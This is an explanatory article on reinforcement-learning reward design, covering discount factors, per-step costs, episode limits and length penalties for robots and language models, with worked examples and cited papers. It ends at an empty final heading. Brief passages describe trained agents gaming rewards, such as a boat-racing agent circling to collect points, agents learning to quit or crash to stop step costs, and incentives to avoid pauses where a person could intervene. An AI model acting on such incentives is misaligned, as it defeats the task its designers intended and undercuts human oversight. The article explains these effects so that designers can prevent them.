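# Discount factors, time pressure and episode length in training with goal-reached rewards

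## Goal-reached rewards, episodes and the ways to charge for time

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a program returns a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. In many tasks the natural reward records only success or failure, such as whether a robot arrived or an answer was right. A *goal-reached reward* is 1 when the system reaches the goal and 0 otherwise.

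A goal-reached reward does not specify how much delay matters. The designer can make a late success count for less than an early one, penalize every step, end attempts at a time limit, or do none of these. The choice largely determines whether training produces a system that hurries, takes shortcuts, or uses as many steps as it can. Designers face the same choice with a robot and with a language model that reasons before it answers, and the same few terms apply to both.

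### A robot and its charging dock

Suppose a robot must drive across a building to its charging dock. Once a second, its sensors supply a *state*, made up of its position, battery level and any nearby obstacles. The control program then picks an *action*, such as forward, left, right or wait, which leads to a new state. The *policy* is the rule for picking actions, here usually a neural network, and training adjusts it. An *episode* is one attempt, which ends when the robot docks, fails (for example, because its battery dies) or reaches the *episode limit* H, the maximum number of steps per attempt. Researchers call this setup a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the state contains everything about the past that affects what happens next.

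The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, and training aims to make its average over many attempts, the *expected return*, as large as possible. The sum may be weighted. With a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

so that a reward loses a factor of γ for every step of delay. At γ = 1 the weights vanish and the return is a plain sum, which researchers call *undiscounted*.

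Researchers adopted discounting partly for mathematical reasons. A process that never ends and gives a reward of 1 on every step has an infinite undiscounted return, while with γ < 1 the total is 1/(1 − γ). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a discount below 1 gives strong convergence guarantees to the classical methods for computing good policies in endless problems. The dock task doesn't need a discount for either reason, because the robot's episodes end, the reward comes at most once, and the return cannot exceed 1 whatever γ is. Here the discount determines how much speed matters, whether or not the designer intended it to.

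### What the undiscounted return measures

Set γ = 1 and pay only for docking. Every episode then has a return of 1 if the robot docks within H steps and 0 if it does not. If it docks with probability p, the expected return is

E[G] = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

Maximising the undiscounted return and maximising the probability of success within the limit are therefore the same problem, exactly and not just approximately.

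Suppose the robot has two routes. The short one takes 40 steps through a busy doorway and succeeds in 80 attempts out of 100. The long one takes 150 steps around the outside and succeeds in 90. With H = 200 and no discount, the short route scores 0.8 and the long route 0.9, so training favours the long one, and its 110 extra steps don't affect the scores. Two policies with equal p tie, even if one takes longer or knocks things over on the way. A discount factor below 1 can make the short route score higher.

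The limit can do this too. With H = 100, the long route never finishes in time and scores 0. Removing the limit causes a different problem. In a closed building, a robot that wanders at random and never breaks down will eventually bump into the dock. A great many policies therefore have p = 1, and the reward provides no training signal for moving from a bad one to a good one.

The identity also depends on the reward coming once, at the end. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a common benchmark in which a robot arm must touch a target. In one version, the arm earns 1 for every step inside the target, and each episode lasts 1,000 steps. An arm that arrives at step 100 and stays there collects about 900, while one that arrives at step 300 collects about 700. This reward is also "1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere", but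 it creates strong time pressure without a discount, so anyone judging a run that others set up needs to know whether success ends the episode.

*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers the case in which every episode runs to the same length H and the reward arrives only at the end. A discount then multiplies every success by the same γ^H, so it doesn't change the ranking of policies. A discount favours early success only when success ends the episode, and for that case the paper recommends setting γ = 1 to optimise success probability exactly.

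A robot that fails one metre from the dock gets the same reward of 0 as one that never left its starting place, so the algorithm has little to learn from early in training. Designers accept this because the alternatives also have faults. A reward for progress, such as reducing the distance to the dock, is more informative but can reinforce the wrong behaviour. In the standard example, a boat-racing game's reward included points for collecting items, and the trained agent circled a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race. A reward for reaching the goal gives the agent fewer ways to get reward without completing the task.

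### Language models as the same problem

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), applies the terms used for the robot to this process. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The action is the next token, which is added to the text to form the new state. Unlike a robot's movement, which can vary if its wheels slip, adding a token always has the same result, so the only randomness comes from the model's own sampling. An episode is one complete response. It ends when the model emits a special end-of-text token or when the response reaches its maximum length, which corresponds to H.

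The reward comes from a *verifier*, a program that compares the final answer with a known solution, or runs the model's code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) formalize this in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*. Every ordinary token earns 0, and the end-of-text token earns 1 if the text before it contains a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If a response reaches the limit without an end token, the verifier checks it as it stands. Under these rules the undiscounted return again equals the probability of success within H. Ayoub and colleagues define accuracy as this return, which is the share of prompts that the model answers correctly on its first try.

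Episode limits for such runs are usually in the thousands of tokens. *BV-Blend* (2026), a training method for verifiable tasks, uses a limit of 8,192 throughout. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) uses about 16,000, chosen so that fewer than 10% of responses would exceed it at the start of training.

The analogy is loose in one respect. The robot can keep trying until it reaches the goal, which ends the episode, but a language model ends its own episode by producing the end-of-text token, which commits it to an answer, right or wrong. Episode length therefore depends on the policy and also influences its training, as Yang and colleagues point out. With γ = 1, further tokens carry no penalty until the limit, so any that raise the chance of a correct answer even slightly are worth writing. This is one reason to expect responses to grow longer.

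The definition of a step also varies. When a model works as an agent, calling tools or issuing commands and reading the results, designers often count each exchange with the environment as one step. *EPO* (2025) does this for agents in two simulated text worlds, with a reward of 0 or 1 on the final turn. The effect of a discount factor depends on the unit it applies to. With γ = 0.95, a success after 20 turns keeps about 36% of its value if the discount applies per turn, while a success after 1,000 tokens keeps almost none if it applies per token.

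### Four settings that put a price on time

A designer has four main controls. In the formulas below, T is the time to goal, N is the number of steps an attempt used whether or not it succeeded, L is the response length in tokens, and S is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

| Setting | Reward for one attempt | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor γ | γ^T × S | γ = 0.99, robot docks after 40 steps: 0.67 |
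| Step cost c | S − cN | c = 0.002, docks after 40 steps: 0.92; never docks in 200 steps: −0.40 |
| Episode limit H | 1 if T ≤ H, otherwise 0 | H = 100, route needs 150 steps: 0 |
| Length penalty with weight α | S − α × f(L) | α = 0.00005, f(L) = L, correct answer of 4,000 tokens: 0.80 |

Ayoub and colleagues don't discount for the first step, so they write γ^(T−1) where others write γ^T. The difference multiplies every policy's return by the same constant, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

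A failed attempt earns 0 under a discount however long it lasted, but under a step cost it loses reward for every step. Vasan and colleagues use only a step cost, with a reward of −1 on every step and no bonus for arrival. When the arm runs out of time, they move it to a new starting position, subtract a penalty for the reset, and let the same episode continue. With a limit of 100 steps and a reset penalty of 20, an arm that times out three times and then reaches the target in 25 steps has a return of −385. Under the more common convention, those would be three failed episodes and one quick success.

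An episode limit of H steps does not penalize time up to step H, but success after that earns no reward. A length penalty can take almost any shape, because the designer chooses the function f. If f is the number of tokens, the penalty is the same as a fixed penalty per step. Other versions apply only above a threshold, or penalize the distance from a target length stated in the prompt.

### How often language-model training leaves time free

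Yang and colleagues report that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ = 1 and that researchers rarely explore other values. Their survey cites two open-source frameworks, TRL and verl, and the documentation of both agrees. The *PPO Trainer* page for TRL, Hugging Face's training library, gives a default of 1.0 (PPO, proximal policy optimization, is a widely used training algorithm), and the example settings in verl's *Config Explanation* use the same value. Recent papers do the same. *Hista and Numca* (2026), on estimating how promising a half-written response is, states γ = 1 in its problem definition, *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) models token generation as undiscounted, and *EPO* makes the same assumption for its agents. *BV-Blend* needs no discount, since every token of a response receives the same advantage regardless of its position.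 All this is evidence about open frameworks and published methods, and weaker evidence about the in-house code of companies that do not publish their settings.

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the usual justification for not discounting, which is that a response always ends, so γ does not have to be below 1 as it does in endless problems. That is correct, but it removes only one reason for discounting. A designer may still have reason to prefer an answer of 500 tokens to an equally good one of 15,000.

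There are exceptions. Ayoub and colleagues discount only the reasoning tokens, to get shorter responses. *ProCredit* (2026) reports that GiGPO, an earlier method for agents, uses γ = 0.95 per turn. *ProCredit* tested both 0.95 and 1 for its own method and chose 1.

A run may mildly penalize longer responses even when `gamma` is set to 1.0 and nobody intended a time penalty. TRL's PPO trainer subtracts from each score a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, summed over all the tokens of the response, so the total tends to grow with length. The setting `lam`, which often appears next to `gamma` and defaults to 0.95 in TRL, controls the trade-off between bias and variance in estimating each token's advantage. A value below 1 does not make late success worth less in the objective.

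### The order of decisions

Each choice constrains the ones after it, so a designer can take them in this order:

1. Calculate what a proposed discount rewards, and how much success probability it would give up for speed.
2. Choose between a discount and a cost per step, which treat failed attempts differently.
3. Set the episode limit, and decide how to score runs that hit it.
4. Check what the chosen settings reward besides speed: damage along the way, skimped preparation, or the avoidance of pauses in which a person could step in.
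5. For a language model, estimate how far responses will lengthen if tokens are free.
6. If responses do lengthen, find the cause before charging for length, since it may lie in the training algorithm and not in the reward.
7. Choose a length penalty for single responses, if one is still needed.
8. For agents that work over many turns, decide whether to charge by the token, by the turn or not at all.
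9. Test the trained model for shortcuts.

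## Calculating what a discount factor rewards

The *value* of a policy is its expected return. Since a discounted success after T steps earns γ^T and a failure earns 0, the value is

V = p × E[γ^T | success].

This is the success probability p multiplied by the average weight of a success. If every success takes T steps, V is pγ^T. A policy can therefore raise V by succeeding more often or sooner, and the designer needs to know the rate at which γ trades one for the other.

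### The effective horizon

People usually summarise a discount factor by its *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), which is the sum of the weights 1 + γ + γ² + …. This horizon is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps for γ = 0.999, so raising γ by 0.009 can relax the time pressure tenfold.

A success that arrives after the effective horizon still has some value. For γ near 1, a success keeps about 37% of its value if it arrives at the horizon, 13% at twice the horizon and 5% at three times the horizon. At γ = 0.99, the value of a success halves every 69 steps.

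The horizon is also measured in steps, not seconds. If an engineer speeds up the dock robot's controller from one decision a second to ten and leaves γ at 0.99, the horizon shrinks from 100 seconds to 10. To keep the original time pressure, the engineer has to set γ to the tenth root of 0.99, about 0.999.

### A slow, sure route against a fast, risky one

Suppose that a slow route succeeds with probability p₁ after T₁ steps, and a fast route with probability p₂ after T₂ steps. The slow route has the higher value when

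p₁γ^T₁ > p₂γ^T₂, that is, when γ^(T₁ − T₂) > p₂/p₁.

The two routes tie at the break-even discount factor

γ* = (p₂/p₁)^(1/(T₁ − T₂)).

Training favours the slow route when the discount factor is above γ* and the fast route when it is below. γ* depends only on the ratio of the routes' success probabilities and the difference in their times, so adding 1,000 steps to both routes would not change it.

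If a slow route succeeds 99% of the time in 200 steps and a fast one succeeds 70% of the time in 50, their expected discounted rewards are equal at a discount factor of (0.70/0.99)^(1/150), or about 0.9977.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Slow route: 99% in 200 steps | Fast route: 70% in 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.133 | 0.424 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 0.363 | 0.545 |
| 0.9977 | 435 | 0.625 | 0.624 |
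| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.810 | 0.666 |
| 1 | unlimited | 0.990 | 0.700 |

At γ = 0.99, the fast route wins by a wide margin. The 150 extra steps multiply the slow route's value by 0.22, so the fast route would still win if it succeeded only 22% of the time. In that case, a designer who left γ at 0.99 out of habit would be training the system to fail nearly four times out of five to save 150 steps. The row for 0.995 shows that a common rule of thumb, that the effective horizon should be about as long as the task, can mislead. The horizon in that row equals the full length of the slow route, and the slow route still loses clearly.

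The break-even point depends on the problem. The dock robot's two routes (80% success in 40 steps, 90% in 150) differ by fewer steps, but their success probabilities are also closer together, so the break-even point rises to about 0.9989. At γ = 0.999, the more reliable route has only a slightly higher expected discounted reward, 0.775 compared with 0.769.

### Gambles on the time of arrival

When the time to goal varies between attempts, the value depends on the average of γ^T, not on γ raised to the average time. At γ = 0.99, a policy that always arrives in exactly 100 steps has a value of 0.366. A policy with an even chance of arriving in 10 or 190 steps also averages 100, but its value is (0.904 + 0.148)/2 = 0.526. Arriving 90 steps early gains 0.538, while arriving 90 steps late loses only 0.218, because γ^T flattens as T grows. This second policy has the same value as one that always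 arrives in 64 steps, so training would favour it over a policy that always takes 70.

The effect fades quickly as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.999, the same comparison gives 0.905 for the sure arrival and 0.908 for the gamble. The effect matters when the spread in arrival times is comparable to the effective horizon.

Economists know this property from studying payments with uncertain dates. *Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience* (2020) explains that anyone who maximises expected discounted utility must prefer a random payment date to a certain one with the same average. In an experiment with real incentives, almost all participants violated this prediction. A designer who adds a discount because users dislike waiting therefore also adds a preference for unpredictable waits, which those users probably don't share.

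*Representations of Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* (Koenig and Liu, 2000) treats a discounted planner as one with a convex exponential utility function, which makes it optimistic under uncertainty. The reward γ^T equals (1/γ)^(−T), so it grows exponentially with time saved, and finishing a few steps early adds more reward than finishing the same number of steps late removes. The paper studies robots near traps from which they cannot recover, such as staircases and steep slopes. Under a discounted goal reward, the best plan may risk the trap even when another plan is certain to reach the goal.

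### The discount as a random deadline

These results are easier to predict if the discounted value is read as the probability of reaching the goal before a random deadline. Suppose there is no discount, but on every step the episode has a probability of 1 − γ of stopping for reasons unrelated to the robot's actions. To succeed after T steps, an attempt must continue through all T steps without being stopped. This happens with probability γ^T, which equals the attempt's discounted value.

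Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009), in *Maximizing the Probability of Attaining a Target Prior to Extinction*, derive this for tasks with a target region and a failure region, such as an aircraft that must reach its destination without a collision. The discounted value equals the probability of reaching the target before both the failure region and the deadline. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is the average number of steps before the deadline. For this reason, *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) calls it a mistake to describe discounted problems as having an infinite horizon.

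In the two-route example, γ = 0.99 means a 1% chance of stopping at every step. Only 13% of attempts last the 200 steps that the slow route needs, while 61% last 50 steps. The slow route's reliability makes little difference, since the deadline ends most attempts before the robot arrives. The chance of stopping on the next step is the same after 10 steps as after 1,000, so a discount alone, unlike a fixed episode limit, doesn't reward hurrying more as an attempt goes on.

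Some tasks have a real hazard of this kind, so their γ can be measured. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives the example of an industrial process with one decision an hour and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. Twenty years is about 175,000 hours, so γ is the 175,000th root of 0.7, or roughly 0.999998. The paper concludes that values extremely close to 1 are normal for long-lasting engineering systems.

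*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) points out that this reading also has a limit, because a single γ gives every state and action the same chance of ending the episode. If the robot is more likely to break down on a ramp than in a corridor, γ cannot represent that difference, so the simulated environment should include breakdowns as events that the policy can learn to avoid. If no such hazard exists, a policy trained with γ = 0.99 has still adapted to one.

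### Putting success first and speed second

Many designers want the policy with the highest chance of success and, if several policies tie, the quickest of them. Setting γ = 1 leaves the ties unbroken, and a low γ gives up success for speed. Ayoub and colleagues show that values just below 1 can avoid both problems, and illustrate the idea with a small example.

Three policies are available. Policies A and B always succeed in either 3 or 4 steps, but A takes the longer path less often. Policy C always finishes in 2 steps and succeeds with probability p. If q is the chance of the longer path and the first step carries no discount, A and B have value (1 − q)γ² + qγ³, while C has value pγ. Let q be 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B, and let p be 0.9. At γ = 1, A and B tie at 1. At γ = 0.95, the values are 0.893 for A, 0.875 for B and 0.855 for C, so the best policy is A, the faster of the two reliable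 ones. At γ = 0.9, C is best, with 0.81 against 0.794 for A, although it gives up one success in ten to save about one step. The switch happens at γ ≈ 0.915. Between that value and 1, the discount only breaks the tie between A and B in favor of the faster policy.

In 1962, the mathematician David Blackwell studied policies that remain optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1, which are now called *Blackwell optimal*. At least one always exists in a problem with finitely many states and actions. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) restates the result as a division of the range of γ from 0 to 1 into a finite number of segments, each with its own optimal policy. The reason is easiest to see in episodes of limited length, where the difference between the values of two policies is a polynomial in γ. The polynomial can cross zero only finitely often,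 so the ranking of the two policies stays the same for every γ above the last crossing.

Below the last crossing, the ranking can change more than once. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes a fork where the left branch gives a reward of 10 at once and the right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50. The right branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ lies between about 0.28 and 0.72. These are not goal-reached rewards, but the example shows that getting the same behaviour at two values of γ does not guarantee the same behaviour at the values between them.

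*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) introduced the *Blackwell discount factor*, the level above which the ranking stays fixed. Its definition is stronger than Blackwell's own, which concerns a policy that stays optimal as γ approaches 1, though other policies might tie with it at any particular γ. Above the Blackwell discount factor, every policy that is optimal for the chosen γ is also Blackwell optimal, so solving the problem once, at one such value, is enough to find a Blackwell optimal policy.

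Ayoub and colleagues work out what Blackwell optimality means for a goal-reached reward. Write ε for 1 − γ and L for the average length of a successful attempt. For small ε, the weight (1 − ε)^n is close to 1 − nε, and averaging over successful attempts gives

V = p × (1 − ε(L − 1)) + remainder,

where L − 1 appears because the first step carries no discount. The remainder is at most ½(H − 1)(H − 2)ε², with H the episode limit.

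As ε shrinks, the length term in the expansion shrinks with it, while any difference in p stays. A policy with a higher success probability than a Blackwell-optimal one would have a higher value once ε was small enough, which contradicts the definition of Blackwell optimality. If two policies have the same p, those terms cancel and the policy with the smaller L has the higher value for small enough ε. Every Blackwell-optimal policy therefore maximises the probability of success and, among the policies that do so, has the shortest successful attempts on average.

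The approximation is accurate only when γ is very close to 1. For the slow route of 200 steps, it gives 0.792 at γ = 0.999, close to the exact 0.810. At γ = 0.99 it gives −0.99, which is meaningless. For a language model with a limit of 8,192 tokens, the bound on the remainder falls below 0.01 only when γ exceeds about 0.99998.

### Limits of the guarantee

The theorem guarantees shorter attempts with no loss of success only where policies tie for the highest success rate. In the two-route example, the 200-step route is the only one with 99% success, so every γ above 0.9977 selects it and saves no steps. Ayoub and colleagues argue that their result calls into question the claimed trade-off between accuracy and response length. They are right if a model has several equally accurate ways to answer, some wordier than others. Whether it does is an empirical question. L also covers only successful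 attempts, so the theorem gives no reason to expect shorter failures.

The existence proof assumes a finite set of policies. A neural network with continuously variable weights can represent infinitely many, and then there may be no threshold. For example, suppose a robot can choose any degree of haste x from 0 to 1, with a success probability of 1 − x² and a time to goal of 100(1 − x) steps. Haste saves time in proportion to x but lowers the success probability only in proportion to x², so a little haste increases the expected discounted reward at every γ below 1. At γ = 0.999 the best choice is x ≈ 0.05, which lowers the success probability by a quarter of a percentage point. At γ = 0.9999 the loss is about a hundredth of that, and it soon becomes too small to matter as γ approaches 1.

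Ayoub and colleagues avoid this problem by considering a model that always chooses the most probable next token, as it might when deployed. With a finite vocabulary and a length limit, only finitely many such policies exist, so a threshold below 1 must exist. The theorem then covers the best of these deployed policies. However, training adjusts the randomised policy, and the proof does not show that training finds the best deployed one.

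The threshold also depends on the problem and is usually impossible to compute in advance. Ayoub and colleagues give a general upper bound, but for a problem with only ten states, deterministic moves and a fixed start, it requires 1 − γ to be around 10^−154, which is too small for a computer's standard number format to distinguish γ from 1. The bound is very loose there, because with deterministic moves the shortest successful route is best for every γ above 0. Some other problems do need a very long effective horizon. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) cites constructions with random transitions in which the effective horizon needed grows like 2^(n/3) with the number of states n, reaching about a million steps at 60 states. These constructions allow general rewards and were designed to be difficult, so they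 show what is possible rather than what a typical task requires.

The break-even formula shows that, in ordinary cases, the difficulty comes from near-ties in success rate. If the dock robot's long route succeeds in 90.0% of attempts and its short route in 89.9%, training favors the long route only when γ exceeds 0.99999. Few designers would want 110 extra steps for a tenth of a percentage point, but Blackwell optimality requires them. For a collection of prompts, Ayoub and colleagues take the largest threshold of any prompt, so one near-tie can determine the discount for the whole set. Strict priority for success is a useful reference point, but most designers are willing to give up a little success for shorter episodes.

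### Picking a value

A designer can start by stating the trade and working backwards. Someone who would give up at most a fraction δ of successes to save k steps should set

γ = (1 − δ)^(1/k).

With γ ≈ 0.9999, giving up 1 success in 100 to save 100 steps breaks even. The break-even loss rises to 1 in 10 at γ ≈ 0.9989 and to 63 in 100 at the familiar γ = 0.99.

If the designer cannot say how long successful attempts will take, the episode limit gives a more cautious rule. A success can never take longer than H steps, so the value always lies between γ^H × p and p. From this, *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* derives that

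γ ≥ (1 − ξ)^(1/H)

keeps every policy's value within ξ of its success probability. The best policy under that discount then has a success probability within ξ of the highest possible. To see this, note that the most reliable policy has a discounted value no more than ξ below its success probability. The winning policy's value is at least as high, and its own success probability is higher still or equal. To lose at most 5 percentage points with a limit of 200 steps, γ must be at least 0.99974. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, it must be at least 0.999994. The rule is conservative because it allows for successes that all arrive on the last step.

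Ayoub and colleagues search for a discount factor instead of calculating a threshold. They first tune the training settings without a discount and record the accuracy, then lower γ by bisection until accuracy begins to fall below that level. They keep the lowest value that preserves it. This finds how far episodes can be shortened without losing accuracy, if they can be shortened at all. In their language-model experiments, accuracy did fall when they lowered γ too far. The search requires a separate training run for every value tried.

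The search also depends on measuring success precisely enough to notice a loss. *Learning Rational Strategies* does this with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound that assumes only that the test attempts are independent. With 1,000 fresh attempts, the measured success rate is within 4.3 percentage points of the true one with 95% confidence. Getting within 1 point takes about 18,400 attempts. A designer who compares two discounts on a few hundred attempts each could easily accept one that lowers the success rate by several points.

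The best discount factor for learning may also differ from the one that describes the designer's preferences. Samiei and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds with ten discount factors from 0.5 to 1, and judged the agents by undiscounted reward and by reward per step. In one task the agent had to collect 40 items in two clusters. When the items lay close together, γ = 0.938 worked best, a horizon of about 16 steps. When the items were spread out, the best value rose to 0.969, or about 32 steps. Larger values also did better when each cluster held 2 items instead of 20.

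Their goal-reaching task is closer to the tasks here, although it adds small penalties for touching lava. The agent had up to 2,500 steps to reach a single goal, and effective horizons from 32 to 512 steps gave the best results. Setting γ = 1 did worse, even though the researchers scored the agents without discounting. This is probably because, without a discount, every position from which the agent will eventually reach the goal has nearly the same value, so the learning algorithm gets little indication of which way to move. Discounting gives positions nearer the goal higher values.

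The experiments used small grids, lookup tables instead of neural networks, and five to ten random seeds per setting, so the particular values will not carry over to a large model. Samiei and colleagues also tried to automate the choice by training a network to combine value estimates with different discounts. In a third task, which mixed a distant prize with nearby ones, that network often gave most weight to discounts that performed poorly on their own. For now, a designer has to try several values and should compare the resulting policies separately on undiscounted success rate and time to goal, because the discounted score already includes the trade-off being tested.

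## Choosing between a discount and a cost per step

A designer who wants a faster system can discount the goal reward, or leave it at full value and subtract a fixed cost for every step. A variant of the second option drops the goal reward and gives −1 on every step until the system reaches the goal. Vasan and colleagues call this a *minimum-time* task, because the policy with the highest return is the one that reaches the goal in the fewest steps on average. All three schemes favour speed, but they score failed attempts differently, and under some of them a system can learn to give up.

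### Where the two rewards agree

If every attempt succeeds after a fixed number of steps T, the discounted return is γ^T and the minimum-time return is −T. Both fall as T grows, so they rank policies identically. When γ is near 1 and attempts are much shorter than the effective horizon, γ^T ≈ 1 − (1 − γ)T, so a discount gives nearly the same return as a goal reward of 1 with a step cost of 1 − γ. For example, a discount of 0.99 and a step cost of 0.01 give returns of 0.904 and 0.90 after 10 steps, 0.67 and 0.60 after 40 steps, and 0.13 and −1.00 after 200 steps.

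A cost per step reduces the return by the same amount for every step before the goal, while a discount reduces it by less with each further step. So if two policies take the same number of steps on average, but one always takes that number and the other varies, their expected returns are equal under a step cost, while under a discount the policy that varies has the higher expected return.

A step cost also has a break-even point. If two routes succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and use N₁ and N₂ steps on average, counting failed attempts, they tie at

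c* = (p₁ − p₂)/(N₁ − N₂).

The slow route succeeds 99% of the time in 200 steps, and the fast one succeeds 70% of the time in 50. If failures take as long as successes, c* is 0.29/150, or about 0.0019. The break-even discount for the same routes was 0.9977, and 1 − 0.9977 is 0.0023, so the two methods nearly agree. If the fast route's failures instead last until a 200-step limit, that route averages 95 steps and c* rises to 0.0028. If it fails by crashing at step 20, it averages 41 steps and c* falls to 0.0018. The break-even discount is the same in all these cases because it doesn't depend on how long failed attempts last.

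Many training runs combine a reward of −1 per step with a discount below 1. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) gives the resulting value of a position d steps from the goal, when the route is certain:

V = −(1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ).

With a cost of 1 per step and a discount factor γ, the return for reaching a goal in d steps is −(1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ). This is γ^d multiplied by a positive constant, minus another constant, so it ranks routes to the goal exactly as a discounted goal reward does, even when arrival times are uncertain. The return also levels off as the distance grows. At γ = 0.99 it can never fall below −100, and a goal 300 steps away has a value of −95, against −98 for one 400 steps away. A designer who chooses a step cost because it treats all steps alike therefore also has to set γ = 1.

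### When giving up pays

Suppose an attempt takes 40 steps and succeeds 30% of the time, but the system can also end the episode on the first step by failing, for example by driving into a wall. With a goal reward of 1 and a step cost of 0.01, trying is worth 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10 and failing immediately is worth −0.01, so training favours failing immediately. With a discount factor of 0.99 instead of the step cost, trying is worth 0.3 × 0.67 = 0.20 and failing immediately is worth 0, so training favours trying.

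| Outcome of one attempt | γ = 0.99, reward 1 at the goal | Reward 1 at the goal, cost 0.01 per step | −1 per step, no goal reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success after 40 steps | 0.67 | 0.60 | −40 |
| Success after 150 steps | 0.22 | −0.50 | −150 |
| Failure after 1 step | 0 | −0.01 | −1 |
| Failure after 200 steps | 0 | −2.00 | −200 |

In the middle column, a success after 150 steps scores worse than an immediate failure. In the last column, every success that takes more than one step scores worse than an immediate failure, so a pure minimum-time reward works only if reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode.

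With a goal reward of 1, trying for N steps beats quitting after one only if p > c(N − 1). Here the attempt would need a success probability above 39%, or the designer would have to lower the cost below 0.0077. The condition is hardest to meet early in training. A finished policy that succeeds 95% of the time in 40 steps would earn 0.55, much more than quitting. But an early policy that succeeds 5% of the time earns −0.35, and it may learn to quit before it learns the task. Once it quits reliably, it seldom reaches the goal, so it gets little evidence that trying is better.

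One remedy is to give every failed attempt the total step cost of a full-length episode, however early it ended. With a limit of 200 steps, an immediate failure then receives a penalty of 2.00, so an agent that keeps trying can never score lower than one that quits.

Discounts and step costs also differ on hard problems. Under a discount, each further step reduces the attempt's remaining value by a fraction 1 − γ, so an attempt with poor prospects loses very little by continuing, whereas a step cost subtracts the same amount regardless of the prospects. For example, if a robot has a 0.5% chance per step of finding its dock, a step cost of c = 0.01 is twice the average gain from another step, and the best policy is to stop looking. With a discount of γ = 0.99 instead, the search has an expected return of 0.33, so the robot does better to continue.

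*CaRT* (2025) trains language-model agents to decide when they have enough information, for example when to stop questioning a patient and let a second model make the diagnosis. Its objective multiplies the final reward by γ^t, where t is the step at which the agent stops. If γ were 0.95 and the diagnosis had a 60% chance of being right, another question would be worth asking if it raised that chance above 63%. If the chance were 10%, the question would only have to raise it above 10.5%. A step cost of 0.05 would require a gain of 5 percentage points in both cases, so it would end hard cases sooner than the discount would. A designer may want that, since failed attempts also use computer time and battery charge.

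The size of the cost matters as much as its form. *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) works through a standard undiscounted textbook example. A robot on a grid of three rows and four columns can leave by an exit worth +1 or one worth −1, and it slips sideways on a fifth of its moves. The −1 exit is four moves from the robot's starting corner, and the +1 exit is five moves away.

- When a step costs less than about 0.022, the robot takes no risk at all. Next to the bad exit it pushes against a wall until a slip carries it away safely.
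- When a step costs between 0.085 and 0.43, it takes the shortest route to the good exit and accepts some risk of slipping into the bad one.
- When a step costs more than 1.63, it goes from the start to the bad exit, because that ends the costs sooner.
- When each step earns a positive reward, it never leaves.

A cap on the total penalty limits the incentive to quit. *RetroAgent* (2026), a language-model agent that plans chemical syntheses, gets a positive reward only for a complete route. Its first 20 calls to a prediction model carry no penalty, and each later call carries a penalty of 0.02, up to a total of 0.3 at 35 calls. If such a penalty also applies to failed attempts and success earns a reward of 1, an attempt of any length is worth making when its chance of success exceeds 0.3.

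With a cost per step, an agent can benefit from failing early only if failure stops the costs. In the staircase tasks of Koenig and Liu, a robot that falls stays stuck. Without a discount, its step costs add up forever, so any plan with a chance of a fall has an expected return of minus infinity. They proved that the best plan under undiscounted step costs therefore reaches the goal with certainty whenever some plan can. Discounting removes this guarantee because it makes the total cost of being stuck finite. If the simulator instead ends the episode at a fall, as many do, falling on the staircase becomes the quickest way to stop the same −1 per step.

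### Faster learning from penalties

Researchers using Q-learning in the 1990s also had a practical reason to prefer step costs. Q-learning keeps an estimate of the return for each action in each state. If all the estimates start at 0, they stay at 0 under a goal reward until the system reaches the goal by chance, so early exploration is random. Under a reward of −1 per step, each action's estimate falls once the system has tried it, so the system turns to untried actions and covers the space systematically.

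*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) describes a 1993 analysis of this effect. With a goal reward, learning time could grow exponentially with the number of states, while with step penalties it grew at most in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Koenig and Simmons, 1996) showed that changing the initial estimates could also make the problem tractable. The benefit therefore comes from initial estimates that are too high, which a designer can also set under a goal reward.

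Sowerby and colleagues repeated the comparison on a line of 60 positions with the goal at the far end and γ = 0.95. Q-learning learned faster from −1 per step than from +1 at the goal, and combining the two worked about as well as the penalty alone. They measured a gap in value between the best and next-best actions of about 0.0024 with the goal reward and 0.0485 with the penalty. The ratio is about 20, which matches the factor of 1/(1 − 0.95) in the formula for discounted step costs. These were small problems with a separate table entry for every state. Neural networks share their estimates across states, so the same advantage may not appear in a large model.

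### Minimum-time rewards on real robots

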